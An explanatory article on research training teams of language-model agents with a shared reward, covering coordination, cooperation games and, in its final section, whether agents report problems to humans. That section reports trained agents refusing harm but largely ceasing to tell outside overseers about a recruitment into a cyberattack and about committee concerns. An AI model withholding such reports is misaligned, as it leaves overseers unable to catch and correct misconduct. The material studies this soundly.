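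One pair of conversations illustrates both problems. Four agents had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies, and one of them knew that the Bayview Warehouse had lost half its roof. In the untrained group, two agents never mentioned their private facts, and all four chose Bayview anyway. After training, the agents shared the missing facts in the first round, and all four correctly chose the only fully staffed site.

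Sharing the underlying data can also help agents correct each other. In another example, each agent had a list of words, and the group had to count how often one word appeared across all the lists. An agent in the trained group miscounted, but it also posted its list, so a teammate spotted the error. Agents in the untrained group exchanged only their counts and ended with a total of 18 instead of 5.

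### Teams working to a deadline

Zarov and colleagues trained much larger teams on longer tasks, such as building software and trading on betting markets. In their system, Avalon-M1, one agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. The agents have a message board, private messages and a shared archive. Any agent can also read another's full record, including its reasoning, and so find information the other hasn't shared.

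Sixteen teams attempt the same task, and the method compares each team's total reward with the average. If a team did better than average, the method makes everything its members wrote more probable. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

A shared reward was not enough to make messages worthwhile in this setting. Suppose a job takes eight hours of work and earns a point for each hour completed. With no deadline, a lone agent eventually earns all 8 points, and a team can't earn more by finishing sooner. With a four-hour deadline, the lone agent earns 4. Two agents that don't talk might do the same work twice and also earn 4, but two that each spend 10% of their time dividing up the job earn 7.2.

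Zarov and colleagues therefore stopped each attempt after a fixed time and counted the reward earned so far. In a typical training step, 35% to 50% of attempts reached the limit. For the rest, finishing sooner did not change the reward.

#### How the teams changed

As training went on, the teams used more computation for communication, both in total and per hour of work. The share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and reviews used about three times as many tokens per hour. Teams also began to hire lead engineers, who wrote much of the software themselves. In teams with a lead, each specialist sent the lead 3.3 times as many messages as it sent any other specialist.

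Specialists also became more helpful. At the start of training, a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in 10% of teams with at least two specialists. By the end, this had risen to about 60%. The average attempt took nearly twice as long by then, which gave agents more opportunities to help, but at the original hourly rate of offers, the extra time would have raised the share only to about 18%.

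Teams that coordinated a moderate amount scored best. Teams spent 12% to 30% of their working time on coordination, depending on their size. Those with a budget of two to four specialists scored best when they spent 5–15% of their time on it, and larger teams scored best at 15–20%. Teams that hardly coordinated and teams that spent more than 40% of their time on it did worse than average. These differences were small, and some teams may have coordinated more because their problems were harder.

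#### What else could explain the changes

Besides giving these teams a collective reward, Zarov and colleagues penalized those that hired fewer agents than their budget allowed, so some of the growth in organization came from a direct incentive. The time limit also rose from two hours to just over five during training. The researchers allowed for this by measuring communication per hour, but that figure would also rise if more agents worked at once.

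Before this training, the agents had already learned from human text and from examples written by another language model, both of which contain plenty of teamwork. The experiment had no comparison group in which each agent had its own reward, so it doesn't show that the collective reward made the agents more helpful.

The team's advantage also mostly disappeared once other systems could use similar amounts of computation. The table shows averages over the 14 benchmarks on which the researchers tested all four arrangements of the trained model.

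| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% |
| One agent that must write as much as the team | 55.9% |
| Eight agents working separately, with the model choosing one answer | 55.5% |
| Team with up to eight specialists | 56.3% |

The team's main advantage was speed. The researchers estimated that it took about a third as long as the single agent that wrote the same amount, and a little over half as long as the eight separate agents. On a benchmark of office work that agents could divide up, the team scored 37.0%, compared with 33.0% and 25.2% for the other two. On one coding benchmark, it scored 41.6%, while an ordinary single agent scored 48.3%.

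### Cooperation outside the training tasks

An agent that has learned to help its own team may not cooperate more in general. Zarov and colleagues tested this at different points in training by putting copies of the model into several games it was never trained on.

In the Stag Hunt, eight players chose in each of three rounds between a safe payoff of 4 and a stag hunt that succeeded only if at least six players joined. The share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. Over the same period, the number of rounds in which groups succeeded fell from 2.97 to 1.47 on average.

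In their written reasoning, nearly all of the agents came to mention the safety of the guaranteed payoff. One agent, for example, argued that six players were unlikely to join the next hunt because only four had joined the first. The agents mentioned self-interest no more often than before, so their reasoning doesn't suggest that they had become more selfish. In terms of the earlier analysis, they seem to have become less confident that their partners would hunt.

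Cooperation also varied in a public-goods game. Agents contributed about half of their money early in training, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half at the end. When agents could punish each other for contributing too little, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

In other games, behavior improved or changed little. In a fishing game, agents asked for about the sustainable amount at every stage, and the fish never ran out. In a game with two rival teams, agents at first spent 56% of their tokens harming the other side, but only 10–12% by the end. They kept most of the tokens this freed up or gave them to their own team, and never put more than 1% into a pool that would have helped both teams.

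Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional. The agents cooperated when the rules enforced it or when it benefited them within the game, and less reliably when they had to trust others. But some changes went in different directions, and the paper reports no results from before step 50. Without a single agent trained on the same tasks for comparison, we can't tell whether the collective reward caused the changes or whether long training of any kind would have had similar effects.

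### Reporting to people outside the team

The researchers also tested whether agents would report problems to humans, running each of three scenarios 30 times at each of ten points in training. Agents almost always refused to do anything harmful themselves, but in two of the scenarios they became much less likely to tell anyone outside their team.

In the first scenario, agents could have taken control from a human committee, but none did in any of the 300 runs. At step 50, agents in every run raised at least one concern with an independent inspector. From step 100 onwards, they did so in at most 7% of runs.

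In the second scenario, other agents tried to recruit the model for a cyberattack that would let them cheat on a test. No agent joined the attack. The share of runs in which an agent reported it to the people in charge of the test fell from 77% at step 50 to 0–3% from step 150. At least one agent still considered reporting in its reasoning in 97–100% of runs up to step 180, although this fell to 70% at the end. The last three tests used different versions of the recruiting agents, but reports had almost stopped before that change.

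The third scenario showed no lasting decline. Agents playing engineers were asked to sign a falsified safety report, and at least 99% refused at every stage. The share that also told the regulator fell from 68% to 36–38%, returned to 68% by step 190 and ended at 53%. The overall change was not statistically significant.

Zarov and colleagues suggest that agents turned inwards because training never rewarded them for reporting to anyone outside the team. This fits the reward, which counts every teammate's success but gives no weight to outsiders. They did not test the explanation, which would require training similar teams with and without a reward for outside reporting. They say they intend to try such a reward in future work.
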